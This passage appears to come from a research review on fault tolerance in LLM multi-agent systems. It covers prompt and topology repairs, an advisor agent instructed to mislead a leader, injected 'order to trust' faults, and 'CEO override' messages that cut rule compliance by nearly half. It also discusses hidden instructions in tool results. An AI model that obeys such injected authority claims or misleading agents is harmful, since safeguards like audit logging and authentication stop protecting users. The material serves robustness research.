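In AG2, better prompts raised scores by about five percentage points with either model. The new topology did nearly as well with GPT-4o, but its small gain with GPT-4 could be due to chance. In ChatDev, the new topology did slightly better than the improved prompts. On ProgramDev, ChatDev produced 8 working programs originally, 11 with better prompts and 13 with the new topology. On HumanEval, it solved about one more problem out of 164 with better prompts.

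Cemri and colleagues conclude that simple fixes are not enough to make these systems reliable and that more fundamental design changes are needed. The ProgramDev result supports this conclusion, since the best version of ChatDev still failed on 19 of 32 requests. It is weaker evidence about prompts in general, because the researchers tried only one set of improved prompts per system.

The comparison is also less clean than the column headings suggest. Both AG2 repairs add verification, one as a section of a prompt and the other as a separate agent. And because the researchers injected no faults, a gain could mean that fewer faults occurred or that the system tolerated more of them. A clearer role might prevent a fault, while an instruction to verify helps catch one that has already occurred.

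*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) continues this work with an automated search, in which a program repeatedly alters a multi-agent system and evaluates the result. Changes to the agents' definitions and communication raised success on a version of ProgramDev from 40% to 47%. A search that could add new verification and communication flows reached 53%. When the search could also change the number and types of agents, the final system had lost its verification, and success fell to 30%.

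The gain from the unmodified system's 40% to 47% is the closest to a test of prompts, but that search changed how agents communicate as well as how their prompts define them. The percentages would fit a set of 30 tasks, in which case the gain is two programs and the final result of 30% is three programs below the unmodified system. That drop is small, but it gives no support for assuming by default that a new topology is the stronger repair.

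### A leader with a misleading advisor

Unlike these repairs, *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* (Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues, 2026) varied prompt wording one phrase at a time. In the system it tested, a leader agent solves a problem with the help of an advisor whose prompt orders it to mislead.

The main problem is to find the pressure loss in a water pipe. The answer depends on a friction factor, which for this slow flow is 64 divided by the Reynolds number, a standard measure of flow conditions. The advisor insists on 25 instead of 64, which gives 0.125 pascals instead of the correct 0.32. The leader can exchange up to five rounds of messages with the advisor before deciding. Both agents run on GPT-4o mini, and each version of the experiment has at least 30 runs.

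The leader's standard prompt has six parts: its role, an introduction to the team, a warning, a goal, an instruction on how to announce a decision, and a request to be concise. The warning reads "Beware of the misleading advice from your advisor." With this prompt, the leader adopted the advisor's answer in 43% of runs, rejected it in 47%, and reached no decision in the rest.

When the warning was removed, the leader adopted the wrong answer in every run. Two vaguer versions without a clear warning, labelled "unusual advisor" and "high stakes", led to the wrong answer in 87% of runs. When the prompt instead used stronger wording, stating that the advisor's suggestions had proved wrong in the past, rejections rose from 47% to 63%, but with 30 runs that is a difference of about five runs.

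Changing the leader's style helped more than strengthening the warning. The rejection rate rose to as much as 87% when the prompt described the leader as authoritative or collaborative, or told it not to be concise. The common factor seems to be response length, because a leader described as both collaborative and concise did not improve in the same way. Wiesmeier and colleagues suggest that a leader with room to write is more likely to solve the problem itself first and then spot the advisor's error. Removing a final step in which new instructions tell the leader to reconsider its decision made no significant difference.

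Warnings do harm when nobody is misleading the leader. In groups with only helpful advisors, a warned leader kept looking for a bad one, and more discussions ended without a decision. The standard warning is also unrealistically precise, since it identifies both the fault and the agent responsible, and a designer who knew that much would remove the advisor.

### Speaking order and names

In groups with several advisors, the first to speak had the most influence. When a helpful advisor spoke before a misleading one, the leader never adopted the wrong answer. When the misleading advisor spoke first, the leader adopted the wrong answer in 30% of runs in one of the paper's comparisons and 46.7% in another. With one helpful and two misleading advisors, the rate was 0% if the helpful one spoke first and 26.7% if it spoke between the other two.

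Two misleading advisors without a helpful colleague led to fewer wrong answers than one did, possibly because the two supported each other too obviously.

When a misleading advisor spoke first, the leader was more likely to adopt the wrong answer if the prompt gave the advisors names or called them experts. Making the advisors anonymous raised the rate at which the leader avoided the wrong answer from 26.7% to 77%. When the helpful advisor spoke first, names and expert titles made almost no difference.

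Wiesmeier and colleagues recommend letting a trusted agent speak first. This is easy to arrange in the harness, but the designer has to know which agent to trust. If the designer picks a faulty agent, that agent holds the most influential position in every run.

### Whether the benefit carries over

The same warning gave very different protection on other problems, since even a suspicious agent still has to find the error. In a beam-bending task, the leader adopted the wrong answer in under 10% of runs when the advisor used the formula for a square or triangular cross-section. It did so significantly more often when the advisor used the right shape but the wrong axis. In arithmetic, the leader accepted a false matrix product in 7% of runs and a false quotient in 50%, because it mistook the quotient for a rounded version of the right answer. When the task was to find a route that crosses every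 link in a network once, the leader seldom accepted a bad starting point, but it accepted a bad complete route in 40% of runs.

Improving ChatDev's prompts also raised its score much less on HumanEval than on ProgramDev, partly because the original system already solved nearly 90% of HumanEval.

There is less evidence on other models. The improved AG2 prompt carried over from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but both come from the same developer. For tool errors, Woo and colleagues found that a note that helped most models choose the right action kept Llama models from stopping when they should have. A prompt that protects one model therefore needs retesting when the model changes.

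When Wiesmeier and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o or the reasoning model o3-mini, the leader no longer adopted the advisor's answer in any run. They conclude that the choice of model matters more than anything else they varied. However, they kept the warning in the prompt, so the comparison does not show whether the stronger models would resist without it. Their measure also counts any answer other than the advisor's as a rejection, so GPT-4o rejected the false answer in every run but gave the correct one in only 62% of them.

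The exact percentages from GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are a poor guide to current models, which are several generations newer. A current model would probably know the friction formula too well to accept the advisor's version, so researchers would need subtler errors to measure what a warning adds. The problem of an agent with nobody to ask is more likely to persist, because even a better model cannot send a question to an agent it has no link to.

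The results for blurred roles, which include a more recent model, GPT-5, give no reason to expect steady improvement. In Table-Critic, GPT-5 scored 79%, while the weaker DeepSeek-V3 scored 91%. Each score is based on more than 300 tasks, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A model that follows its prompt more closely may also follow the faulty parts more closely.

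## What the models' own reasoning contributes

A prompt can instruct an agent to look for mistakes, but the model still has to find them. In reasoning-level tolerance, a model repairs a problem that no instruction covers. This depends on several abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

### Four steps from noticing to acting

Suppose the verifier in the sales example has the manager's question about the third quarter and receives "3.9 million, April to June". The company's financial year starts in January, so April to June is the second quarter. The verifier has to notice the mismatch, work out whether the message or the question is wrong, get the right figure, and put it in the report. Jia and colleagues found both successes and failures at each of these steps in their logs.

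| Step | Behaviour when it works | Behaviour when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An agent recognises that the user's goal is vague | An agent accepts a false statement and acts on it |
| Locate | An agent identifies a faulty tool call | An agent judges a message independently but does not recognise the error in it |
| Find or infer | An agent restores missing information from an outside source | An agent ignores the gap and continues |
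| Act | An agent detects conflicting instructions and asks for clarification | An agent detects the conflict but has no way to ask |

Agents failed to locate an error in runs with the blind trust fault. According to Jia and colleagues, these agents kept to their original roles despite the injected order, but they explained the wrong input away instead of challenging it. The logs also record agents skipping the impossible parts of a plan and carrying on. A run like this can succeed even if the model never worked out what was wrong.

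The logs do not show how often each step fails. Jia and colleagues report that reasoning-level tolerance started in 100% of runs with invented facts, contradictory requests or vague requests. But the behaviours they list for these faults include failing to notice anything, so the 100% figure cannot measure how often agents noticed the fault.

### Which step fails most often

A benchmark from October 2026 gives better evidence on the separate steps. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, gave 13 models the role of main agent in 1,000 decision tasks. The main agent has to decide which of three candidates, if any, meets a set of conditions, and then calculate a number such as a total payment. Its colleagues hold the records, and it needs evidence from all of them. Each task runs once with reliable colleagues and once with each of three problems affecting one colleague:

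- Misaligned: the colleague sends plausible evidence for the wrong context, such as an April clearance when the task needs the one for March.
- Incomplete: the colleague sends something true but too vague, such as "5–30 years" of experience when the exact figure is 17.
- Missed: the colleague does not answer the first request.

The main agent can still get the right information if it asks for it properly, so a wrong answer here does not mean the fault destroyed the evidence. The table shows the accuracy of seven of the models.

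| Main agent | Reliable | Misaligned | Incomplete | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 98.8% | 91.2% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Qwen4-Max | 98.2% | 85.1% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 74.1% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 45.8% | 77.0% | 97.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 99.1% | 45.5% | 90.5% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% | 14.5% | 73.8% | 89.3% |

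Most models handled a missing reply well, but Muse-Glimmer-30B did not. Evidence from the wrong context harmed performance far more, and a model's ability on the clean tasks poorly predicted the size of the effect. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more accurate than Claude Opus 5 when working with reliable agents, but about half as accurate as Claude Opus 5 when working with a misaligned one.

The traces suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol lost so much accuracy because it often sent no corrective follow-up. It sent one in 46.6% of the misaligned runs, compared with 90.8% for Claude Opus 5. Each rate is close to that model's accuracy, which suggests that both models usually reached the right answer once they had asked. The missing follow-ups do not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked the mismatch or noticed it and went ahead. All models ran with their default reasoning settings, which may account for part of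 the gap.

A further experiment on six models added hints to the same interaction. The hints stated, in increasing detail, that something needed recovery, which exchange it concerned, what was wrong, and what to do. With a missing reply, five of the six models performed close to normal without any hint. With incomplete evidence, all six came close to normal once the hint named the right action. With misaligned evidence, four models approached their normal accuracy as the hints became more specific, so their main weakness was noticing the problem and choosing a repair. The other two stayed far below normal even when told what to do. They had trouble carrying out the repair or revising a conclusion they had already drawn.

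Several faults at once made recovery much harder. When three colleagues each had a different problem, accuracy fell to 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 45.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Based on the single-fault results, accuracy would have been about 35% and 66% if the three problems had affected the models independently. A model that has just repaired one piece of evidence may be less likely to question the next, though the difficulty of keeping track of several open requests could also explain the shortfall.

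### Where the stronger model helped

Jia and colleagues compared GPT-5 with DeepSeek-V3 in three systems. GPT-5 solved more tasks in all three when there were no faults. In MetaGPT, which simulates a software company, it also had higher robustness scores under two semantic faults.

| Fault in MetaGPT | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 45.34% | 23.29% |
| Unworkable plan | 55.90% | 43.84% |

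They attribute these gains to MetaGPT's shared message pool. An agent running on GPT-5 could compare a false statement with the original task specification, see the contradiction and retrieve the correct information from an earlier message. DeepSeek-V3 had the same pool, so the pool alone was not enough. They also report that, with invented facts, architectural protection started in 42.2% of GPT-5's runs and only 5.5% of DeepSeek-V3's, although both models ran in the same structure. The stronger model apparently made more use of that structure.

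Part of the gap may come from lucky successes in the clean runs, which probably lower DeepSeek-V3's scores more than GPT-5's. If every task had an 89% chance of success with DeepSeek-V3 and 99% with GPT-5, correcting for this would narrow the gap from 22 points to about 20 for invented facts, and from 12 points to about 7 for unworkable plans. The benefit against invented facts is therefore well supported, but it could be small for unworkable plans.

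Camel gained little from the stronger model. Its two agents have no shared record to check, and Jia and colleagues add that false information in Camel came mainly from outside, such as from corrupted web content. An agent has to read the page again to correct such errors, because better reasoning about the same corrupted text does not help much. "Hallucination" thus covers somewhat different faults in the two systems. Camel also solved few tasks in the clean runs, so chance could easily hide a true gain of ten points.

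### The judge that had orders to trust

In one fault test of Table-Critic, a system that answers questions about tables, Jia and colleagues ordered the judging agent to trust the generating agent unconditionally, then inserted errors into the generating agent's reasoning. GPT-5 scored 6.32%, while DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model, scored 70.61%. These percentages are consistent with 22 of 348 tasks and 221 of 313, so sampling error cannot explain the gap.

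The researchers attribute the difference between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 to GPT-5's stricter obedience to instructions. GPT-5's judge accepted the wrong reasoning as ordered, so the system never began the step that refines a rejected answer. DeepSeek-V3's judge often ignored the order and challenged suspicious answers. The researchers call this an accidental recovery mechanism. They recommend "conditional compliance", in which an agent pauses or raises a flag when its instructions contradict each other or the evidence, and checks them before doing anything irreversible.

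This is plausible, but the paper offers little direct evidence for it. It reports that GPT-5's judge accepted wrong reasoning in about 93.68% of the failed cases. But 6.32% of all tasks failed, and the two figures add up to exactly 100%, so the 93.68% is probably not a separate count of the judge's decisions.

The other two systems also fit the explanation poorly. MetaGPT and Camel scored 0% under blind trust. Jia and colleagues attribute this to strict obedience and make no exception for DeepSeek-V3, but a model that tends to ignore such orders should have ignored some of them there too. DeepSeek-V3 may have been inclined to reject the orders in all three systems but able to act on that inclination only through Table-Critic's loop, which would reconcile the results.

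DeepSeek-V3's judge might also reject many answers regardless of its prompt, and so start repairs without detecting any error. Two control runs would help separate the explanations. One would give the judge the damaged prompt but leave the generator's reasoning intact, to measure how often each model rejects good answers. The other would insert the errors but leave the prompt intact, to measure how well each model detects them.

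Even if obedience is the cause, the result covers only two models, one system and one kind of instruction. The fault in this test is an instruction, so a model does better by disobeying it. A judge that ignored its role prompt would do well here but badly in a system whose prompt correctly told it to reject any answer without a source.

### Wrong instructions and newer models

Later work on code repair partly tests whether stronger models are more obedient. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five models 538 faulty Python programs to repair. The models received a correct diagnosis of the bug, a confident diagnosis that blamed the wrong part of the program, or no diagnosis. One program misspelt a method's name in its definition, so a call to that method failed. The false diagnosis blamed the rule for turning right in a different method.

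When asked separately whether a false diagnosis identified the real bug, the models mostly answered that it did not, but they often did not use this ability when solving problems. They solved fewer problems with a false diagnosis than with a correct one, and three of them, Qwen3-Coder, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did worse than with no diagnosis at all.

The separate question may exaggerate that gap, because it prompts a check that a model might never make when asked only for a repair. The paper's significance test compares correct diagnoses with false ones, so it does not measure the gap. It would show a difference even if a model ignored every false diagnosis, because a correct one gives the bug's location. These three models did worse with a false diagnosis than with none, which is better evidence that the false diagnoses misled them.

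GPT-5.3 Codex resisted false diagnoses best and also repaired the most programs within two attempts without guidance. GLM-5 was harmed the most. These results count against a general rule that stronger models follow wrong instructions more closely. They do not replicate the Table-Critic result, because the false instruction was part of a single agent's task, and the agent's role prompt was intact.

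Showing the models that their repairs had failed did not make them more resistant to false diagnoses. Over five further rounds of false diagnoses, each with a failing test, the rate at which they escaped the bad guidance stayed flat. These rounds included only problems where the false diagnosis had already made the program worse, so they probably overrepresent cases where the model was easy to mislead. Higher reasoning settings did not help in a sample of 100 problems, partly because most models used up their token allowance before writing any code. A larger allowance might have given a different result.

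*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on DeepSeek-V3's apparent disobedience. The benchmark tests whether agents in a multi-agent system follow rules such as requiring two-factor authentication or recording actions in an audit log. Messages claiming authority, such as a "CEO override", lowered compliance by nearly 49% on average. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-70B were among the worst, with compliance rates of 36% or less. A model that holds only loosely to its earlier instructions could produce both this low compliance and the disobedience seen in Table-Critic. Ignoring the earlier instruction protected the system in Table-Critic because that instruction was the fault, but the rules in the compliance tests were safeguards.

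### Model size and faulty tools

Two studies compare how different models handle faulty tools, though both test single agents. Iannillo and colleagues ran two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 25 tasks in three agent frameworks. Injected tool faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

The model with 120 billion parameters did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the one with 20 billion. The estimated difference in that share was −0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to 0.37). This interval is too wide to support a claim as firm as the paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". The two models also scored almost the same without faults (8.37 and 8.13 on completed runs), so the experiment tests the effect of size more than the effect of ability.

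In runs with faults, the larger model completed 91.1% and the smaller one 95.6%. About half of that gap was also present in runs without faults, and the rest could be due to chance. The larger model also encountered more faults per run, 4.6 on average compared with 3.9. When it finished, its answers scored slightly higher, at 3.68 compared with 3.26.

The researchers read reasoning traces from the larger model in one framework and found none in which the agent worked out whether an error was permanent. The agent typically assumed that it had used the wrong parameters, then repeated the call with a small change or tried a similar tool. One agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row. These agents noticed the error but failed to locate its source, and repeating the call was usually futile because most of the faults in the mix were permanent.

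Some agents got around a failed tool by using what the model had learned in training. When one agent was denied access to a tool that lists conferences, it answered from memory and scored 9.4. This works for well-known conferences, but a company's latest sales figures are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

*AgentCheck*, the workbench that alters tool results, has ten scenarios for each of 12 fault types, which fall into three groups. Tool errors include timeouts, refusals of access and renamed fields. Silent data faults are outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results that arrive without an error message. Malicious content includes hidden instructions and planted falsehoods. The table shows how many scenarios each model passed, by type of fault.

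| Model | Tool errors (of 40) | Silent data faults (of 40) | Malicious content (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 | 19 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash ran in two agent loops and had the same group totals in both, so the loop made little difference for that model. Every model did worst on silent data faults, which account for DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek passed nine of ten scenarios with an empty result and eight of ten with an irrelevant answer, but only five of ten with outdated data, no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4.1 mini. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three of the five agent set-ups reported it as current, although the result included the year.

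With ten scenarios per fault type, a difference of one or two means little. The developers also wrote the scenarios for silent data faults themselves, and they present the pattern as a hypothesis. However, a test on Llama 3.3 70B is consistent with it. Automatic retries raised the model's score on timeouts from three out of ten to ten out of ten, but its score on outdated data went from four to three.

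The order of difficulty seen in tests with tools seems to carry over to multi-agent systems. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also found that most models handled a missing reply much better than a plausible wrong one. The size of the losses does not carry over, because the other agents in their benchmark answer correctly when asked the right question, whereas a permanently broken tool never gives the right answer. In a larger team, another agent may also catch an error the first one missed, or pass it on. Tests with tools also cannot show how a model treats a defect in its own role prompt.

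### Coverage of current models

Researchers have tested several models from 2026 under injected faults, but mostly on faults in messages and evidence.

| Fault | Most recent models tested | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, vague or missing reply from a colleague | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen4-Max, Hy4 | Main agent with scripted colleagues | Huang, Zhang and colleagues |
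| Adversary that overstates its confidence | GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents seeking agreement | Lee and colleagues |
| Lost, late or damaged messages | DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B | Three topologies | Zhou and colleagues |
| False diagnosis of a bug | GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 | Single agent | Jaiswal and colleagues |
| Faulty tool results | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Single agent | *AgentCheck* |
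| Order to trust another agent | GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 | Three multi-agent systems | Jia and colleagues |

None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, all released or announced in September 2026. None repeats the Table-Critic experiment with a 2026 model either, so it is unknown whether a judge running on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 would follow an order to trust when the evidence contradicts it.

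## How to credit survival to one source

Under the blind trust fault, only Table-Critic on DeepSeek-V3 kept most of its successes. Its survival seems to have required both a model that would reject a wrong answer and a loop that sent rejected answers back for repair. If both were necessary, a researcher cannot tell from the log of a successful run how much credit each deserves. Any division of the credit depends on what the researcher compares the run with.

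### Labelling the logs

*MAS-FIRE* derives its division into architecture, rules, prompts and reasoning from labelled logs. Four team members independently read logs and described what the agents did, then merged and split their categories until these stopped changing. GPT-5 applied the final categories to the remaining logs. On held-out logs, its labels agreed with the human ones at a kappa of 0.94.

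Jia and colleagues then calculated three rates for each fault and each source of tolerance:

Trigger rate = tasks in which a protective behaviour starts ÷ tasks with an injected fault

Local repair rate = tasks in which that behaviour corrects the fault ÷ tasks in which it starts

Final success rate = tasks that end correctly ÷ tasks in which it starts

The rates help locate a weakness. A system with the lowest rates reported for tool-call faults (85%, 100% and 61%) would repair the fault in 85 of 100 tasks and complete 52 of those. Its designer should look at why the other 33 fail after the repair, because better detection could help with at most the 15 tasks that were never repaired.

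The final success rate does not measure what a source contributed. It counts every success that follows a protective behaviour, including those that would have happened anyway, and the same success can count towards two sources. For example, MetaGPT on GPT-5 with invented facts had a robustness score of 45.3%, and architectural protection started in 42.2% of runs. On these figures alone, the share of runs that succeeded without architectural protection could be anything from about 3% to 45%. Reasoning counts as active in every run, so its final success rate equals the system's overall score of about 45%, whatever that share is.

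The prompt level has the same problem, since any fault in a role prompt counts as triggering it. Even a system whose prompts contained no protective wording would have a trigger rate of 100%.

The high kappa shows that GPT-5 and the human readers chose the same descriptions, but not that those descriptions identify causes. Two readers can agree that an agent "identifies and corrects" a bad tool call without knowing whether the correction depended on the parser's error message, the model's inference or both. GPT-5 also labelled logs from its own test runs. A separate kappa for each tested model would show whether GPT-5 judged its own runs differently.

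### Protections that fit two categories

Credit also depends partly on how the categories are defined. Jia and colleagues classify retries and parsers as architecture, but both are usually fixed code that runs when a condition is met, which is their definition of a rule. Reclassifying them as rules would give rules most of the credit for surviving tool faults, without any change to the systems.

| Protection | Category in *MAS-FIRE* | Other plausible category | A change that would test it |
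|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic retry | Architecture | Rules | Switch off the retry code |
| Debate between agents | Reasoning | Architecture | Let the agents answer without reading each other |
| Critique loop | Architecture | Reasoning | Remove the judge, or change only its model |
| Judging independently despite an order to trust | Prompt | Reasoning | Run the same damaged prompt on another model |

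In the last row, an agent ordered to trust another agent still judges its input. Jia and colleagues count this as a success of the prompt level because the agent kept to its original role. But the order to trust is also part of the prompt, so the model had to favour one part over the other.

The last column suggests a more practical way to define a protection, as whatever a specific change to the system removes. Researchers who disagree about whether a retry is a rule or a piece of architecture can then still agree on how many tasks fail without it.

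### Changing one part in matched runs

Zhou and colleagues made changes of this kind on 1,408 faulted cases with known outcomes under all three of their topologies and all three model configurations. They took the cases in which one system failed, changed either its topology or its model, and counted how many of them then succeeded. Switching to Flat, the topology with an extra link for evidence, recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures. Changing the model recovered 0.2% to 4.5%.

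The two changes recovered mostly different cases. The researchers measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of cases in both sets divided by the number in at least one, and found values between 0 and 0.047. These values are low partly because the sets differ in size. If one change recovers 0.2% of the failures and the other recovers 19.3%, their similarity cannot exceed about 0.01, even if the larger set contains every case in the smaller one. The low overlap is more informative where the model change recovered 4.5%, since the similarity would be at least 0.17 if the larger set contained the smaller one.

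Some of the cases that a new model recovers might also have succeeded on a second attempt with the old one. Rerunning the unchanged system and counting how many failures it recovers would give a baseline for such small percentages.

The comparison favours topology because all the faults are in messages, and Flat's extra link is never damaged. When a message is lost in a chain, a better model can't reason about evidence it never receives. When a fault leaves the evidence available, the choice of model can matter more than topology. In the *Beyond Perfect Teammates* tests with misaligned evidence, accuracy ranged from 14.5% to 91.2% across models in the same structure.

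How much a topology change recovers also depends on the mix of faults. Flat's gains over Sequential average about 22 points across the five faults compared earlier, close to the recovery found in the 1,408 cases. The change would have recovered roughly two-thirds of the failures if the only fault had been lost evidence, but almost none if it had been lost requests.

The range of models was also narrow. None of the three configurations used a frontier model, so changing the model made a fairly modest difference in ability.

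Any move to Flat starts from Sequential or Hierarchical, where another effect of the model is hidden. In the main experiment, all three models lost 96.5% to 97.2% of their clean successes under those two topologies. Under Flat, one model lost 36.8% and another lost 61.6%. The choice of model therefore made a difference of about 25 points when the structure delivered the evidence, and almost none when it withheld it. A researcher who changed only the model of a Sequential system would miss that difference.

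### Regression over many configurations

A regression can estimate several effects at once from systems that differ in several ways. Kim and colleagues tested nine models in five architectures on four benchmarks, and eight models in the same architectures on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. Every configuration used the same task prompts and tools, with a matched budget averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

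The researchers used a regression to predict each configuration's success rate from the model's ability, the number of tools and agents, the success rate of a single agent, and measures of coordination such as how many messages the agents exchange. They judged the regression by its cross-validated R², the share of the variation in success rate that it predicts in configurations left out of the fitting. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the regression does no better than predicting the average success rate every time.

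| Information in the regression | Cross-validated R² |
|---|---|
| Model ability, number of tools, number of agents | 0.360 |
| Adding the measures of coordination | 0.363 |
| Adding the single agent's success rate | 0.358 |
| Adding interactions between these | 0.373 |

The table gives little support for Kim and colleagues' description of the coordination measures as a substantial improvement. The gain from the first row to the last is 0.013, while the standard deviation between rounds of cross-validation is 0.170.

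Architecture can have a large effect, but its direction depends on the task. Compared with a single agent, the centralized architecture improved performance on financial analysis by 80.8%, while the independent one lowered success on planning in Minecraft by 70.0%. The average change over all benchmarks and multi-agent architectures was only −0.3%. Such opposite effects cancel in a regression unless it includes the right interaction between architecture and task. The full regression was better at ranking than at predicting exact scores. It identified the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a version that used only model ability and 20% for guessing. Those configurations came from benchmarks that were also used to fit the regression, and it predicted success rates less well on an unfamiliar benchmark.

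A researcher needs the separate coefficients to divide credit, but they are less reliable than the ranking. The paper gives each coordination measure a single value per architecture. With five architectures, a regression can separate at most four such effects, but this one contains five coordination measures as well as the number of agents. Unless the values of these quantities also varied between models, their separate coefficients mean little.

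The 260 results also come from only six benchmarks, so they are not 260 independent observations. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, most of the significant predictors stopped being significant. The single agent's success rate held up most clearly, but this mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team. The researchers present it as confirmation that extra agents help less where one agent already does well. However, that claim depends on the interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents, which they downgrade to a "directional pattern". The claim does have other support, because a threshold of about 45% single-agent success gave the right prediction in 94% of 16 further comparisons.

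Token budgets are hard to equalize. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the hybrid architecture 44.3. The two solved nearly the same share of tasks, so if they had used equal numbers of tokens, their success per 1,000 tokens should have been similar. The paper reports 67.7 for the single agent and 13.6 for the hybrid, which suggests that it matched only some of the tokens.

The study held the task prompts constant, so it cannot estimate the effect of their wording. It also injected no faults, so it measures ordinary success rather than fault tolerance. A regression on survival would need runs of every configuration with and without injected faults.

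### Testing every combination

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the parts under study, so it can show whether one part's effect depends on another. Suppose a designer is considering adding a critic and a stronger model to the sales system, and tests all four versions with an injected fault. The numbers in this example are invented.

| System | Success with the fault |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 20% |
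| Critic only | 50% |
| Stronger model only | 30% |
| Both parts | 80% |

Together, the critic and the stronger model add 60 points. Added separately to the original system, the critic adds 30 points and the stronger model adds 10, for a total of 40. The complete system loses 50 points without the critic and 30 without the stronger model, for a total of 80. The totals differ because the critic adds 30 points with the weaker model and 50 with the stronger one. Adding the parts separately leaves out these extra 20 points, and removing them separately counts them twice.

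The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the total by averaging each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could arrive:

- If the critic comes first, it adds 30 points (20 to 50), and the model then adds 30 (50 to 80).
- If the model comes first, it adds 10 points (20 to 30), and the critic then adds 50 (30 to 80).

The critic's average is 40 points and the model's is 20, which add up to 60. The same rule works for any number of parts, but the number of systems to test doubles with each added part, so three parts require eight systems and four require 16.

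Applied to the measurements from Zhou and colleagues, this method gives a different result from single swaps. Under Flat, the model least affected by faults kept 63.2% of its clean successes and the most affected kept 38.4%. Under Sequential, both kept about 3%. Going from the worse model under Sequential to the better one under Flat adds about 60 points, and the method assigns about 48 of them to the topology and about 12 to the model. Changing only the model under Sequential would have given it almost no credit. These figures are a rough illustration because each percentage is relative to that configuration's own clean successes, and picking the best and worst of three models after seeing the results probably exaggerates the model's share.

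Success under a fault depends on general ability as well as fault tolerance. Suppose the four versions of the sales system solve 60%, 65%, 85% and 90% of the tasks without the fault, and that each version solves a task with the fault only if it also solves it without the fault. Their robustness scores, the share of those tasks they still solve with the fault, are then 33%, 77%, 35% and 89%. Using these scores, the Shapley value is about 49 points for the critic and 7 for the model. Much of the model's earlier credit came from solving more tasks whether or not there was a fault.

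Averaging equally over orders is a convention that does not suit every decision. Someone considering removing the critic from the complete system needs to know that success will drop by 50 points, and the Shapley value of 40 would understate the loss. Someone with the original system and money for one improvement should compare the gains from adding each one alone, which are 30 and 10 points. All of these numbers can be calculated from the same four results, so a study is more useful if it publishes those results than if it publishes only the shares.

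### Finding the step that went wrong

Much recent work on diagnosing multi-agent systems is about failure localization. *EAGER* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes methods such as Who&When and AgenTracer as identifying which agent made which error at which step. These methods look for something to correct in a run that failed. Crediting tolerance to a source is a different problem because it starts from runs that survived, which may contain no uncorrected error.

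The usual target is the decisive error, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define in *DCFA* as the earliest action that, if corrected, would turn the failure into a success. If no single correction would do that, it is the action whose correction helps most. The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs with the decisive error marked, 126 from automatically generated systems and 58 from hand-built ones. The table shows how often four methods found the exact step, averaged over six models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

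| Method | Generated systems (8.7 steps on average) | Hand-built systems (51.6 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Give a model the whole log at once | 20.8% | 3.7% |
| Go through the log step by step | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| ECHO | 32.3% | 16.7% |
| DCFA | 44.8% | 20.7% |

The best of these methods missed about four out of five decisive errors in the longer logs. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

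DCFA maps which steps depend on which, then corrects the steps in order, has a model predict the resulting answer, and credits each step with the predicted improvement. It needs the correct answer and relies on a prediction instead of rerunning the system. By contrast, *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgenTracer's developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on logs annotated using fault injection and counterfactual replay, which reruns the system from a changed step.

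Correcting steps in a single order makes sense for a run, because later steps depend on earlier ones, but the parts of a system have no such order. In the invented example, the critic would get either 30 or 50 points under a fixed order, depending on which part the researcher listed first.

Finding the step where a run went wrong doesn't establish which protection would work best. In one run that Wang and colleagues examined, the agents had to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. One agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution from them at step 12. DCFA correctly chose step 12 as the point where the run went wrong. The best protection could still be a rule that checks for missing definitions, a second search, an instruction not to guess, or a stronger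 model. To find out, a developer would have to run the task again with each one.

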